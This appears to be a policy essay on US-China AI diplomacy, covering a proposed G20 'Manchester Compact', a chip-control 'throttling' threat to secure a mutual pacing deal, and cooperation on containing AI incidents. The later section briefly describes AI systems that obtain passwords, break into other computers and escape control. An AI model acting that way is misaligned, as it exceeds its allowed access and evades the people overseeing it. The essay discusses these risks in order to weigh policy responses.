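On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The American and Chinese statements lack independent checks, but Britain hasn't yet shown who would carry them out or whether the two leading countries would admit the inspectors.

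### A threat and an offer

China has a good reason to be wary of a deal that slows it and the United States equally. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed. It would then reach each American milestone twelve months late instead of six, and if the limit stayed in place it would never catch up. Amodei presents preserving the American lead as an advantage of his plan, in essays that Chinese officials can read.

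Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling", which means holding China's AI back, to bring about a mutual pacing deal. The United States would tighten limits on China if it refused, but would spare it those limits if it slowed down too.

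Suppose, for illustration, that China values its prospects without a deal at 40 and a deal that leaves it permanently in second place at 30. It would refuse the deal. If throttling would cut its prospects without a deal to 20, it would do better to sign, but it would have strong reason to cheat later. If the United States also improved the terms until the deal was worth 45, China would sign even without the threat and would have more reason to comply. Better terms would therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed.

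The threat also needs assurance, because it fails if China expects to be throttled whatever it does. The United States has restricted China's access to chips for years, and its new licensing rule for data centres abroad took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Washington could offer to relax the rule in return for pacing. But if Chinese officials think American politicians will keep adding restrictions anyway, they will see nothing to gain by agreeing.

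Supporters of a capability lead would also dislike the offer, since relaxing export controls could let China catch up. A threat to sell China fewer chips is at least easier to believe than a threat to bomb its data centres, because the United States has restricted chip sales before without causing a war.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that talks on pacing require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is true of starting talks, but an agreement will last only if each government believes the other still finds it worthwhile, so reliable checks matter a great deal.

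### Cooperation without slowing down

Some people think the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety without trying to control how fast AI develops. Zhang and Du (2026), in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race*, argue that the United States has a security interest in cooperating even if it doesn't trust China, share its best models or slow down.

Zhang and Du start from the fact that AI systems can now act on their own, writing code, obtaining passwords and getting into other computers. An attack by such a system could spread through software that both the United States and China use, or through third countries, before anyone contained it. Neither country would gain from that. Zhang and Du therefore want narrow cooperation focused on containing incidents, which the new channel could help with.

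Sharing warnings needs much less verification than a limit on training. When one country warns another about an attack, the second can look for it on its own networks, and it loses little by listening even if it suspects the motive. Getting anyone to send the warning is harder. Zhang and Du point out that disclosing a failure makes everyone else safer but hurts whoever discloses it, and may show attackers where to strike. A government might also hesitate to admit that an AI had escaped if doing so revealed how capable its secret models were. Rules about what to report, and a promise not to punish honest reports, would make disclosure more likely.

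This kind of cooperation could satisfy people who think superintelligence is some way off, or that developers will learn to control it as they go. It would be much less adequate for anyone who shares Lifland's view that safety research needs many more years. A channel for incidents is useful only while people can still contain them, and both countries would keep building systems that might make containment impossible.
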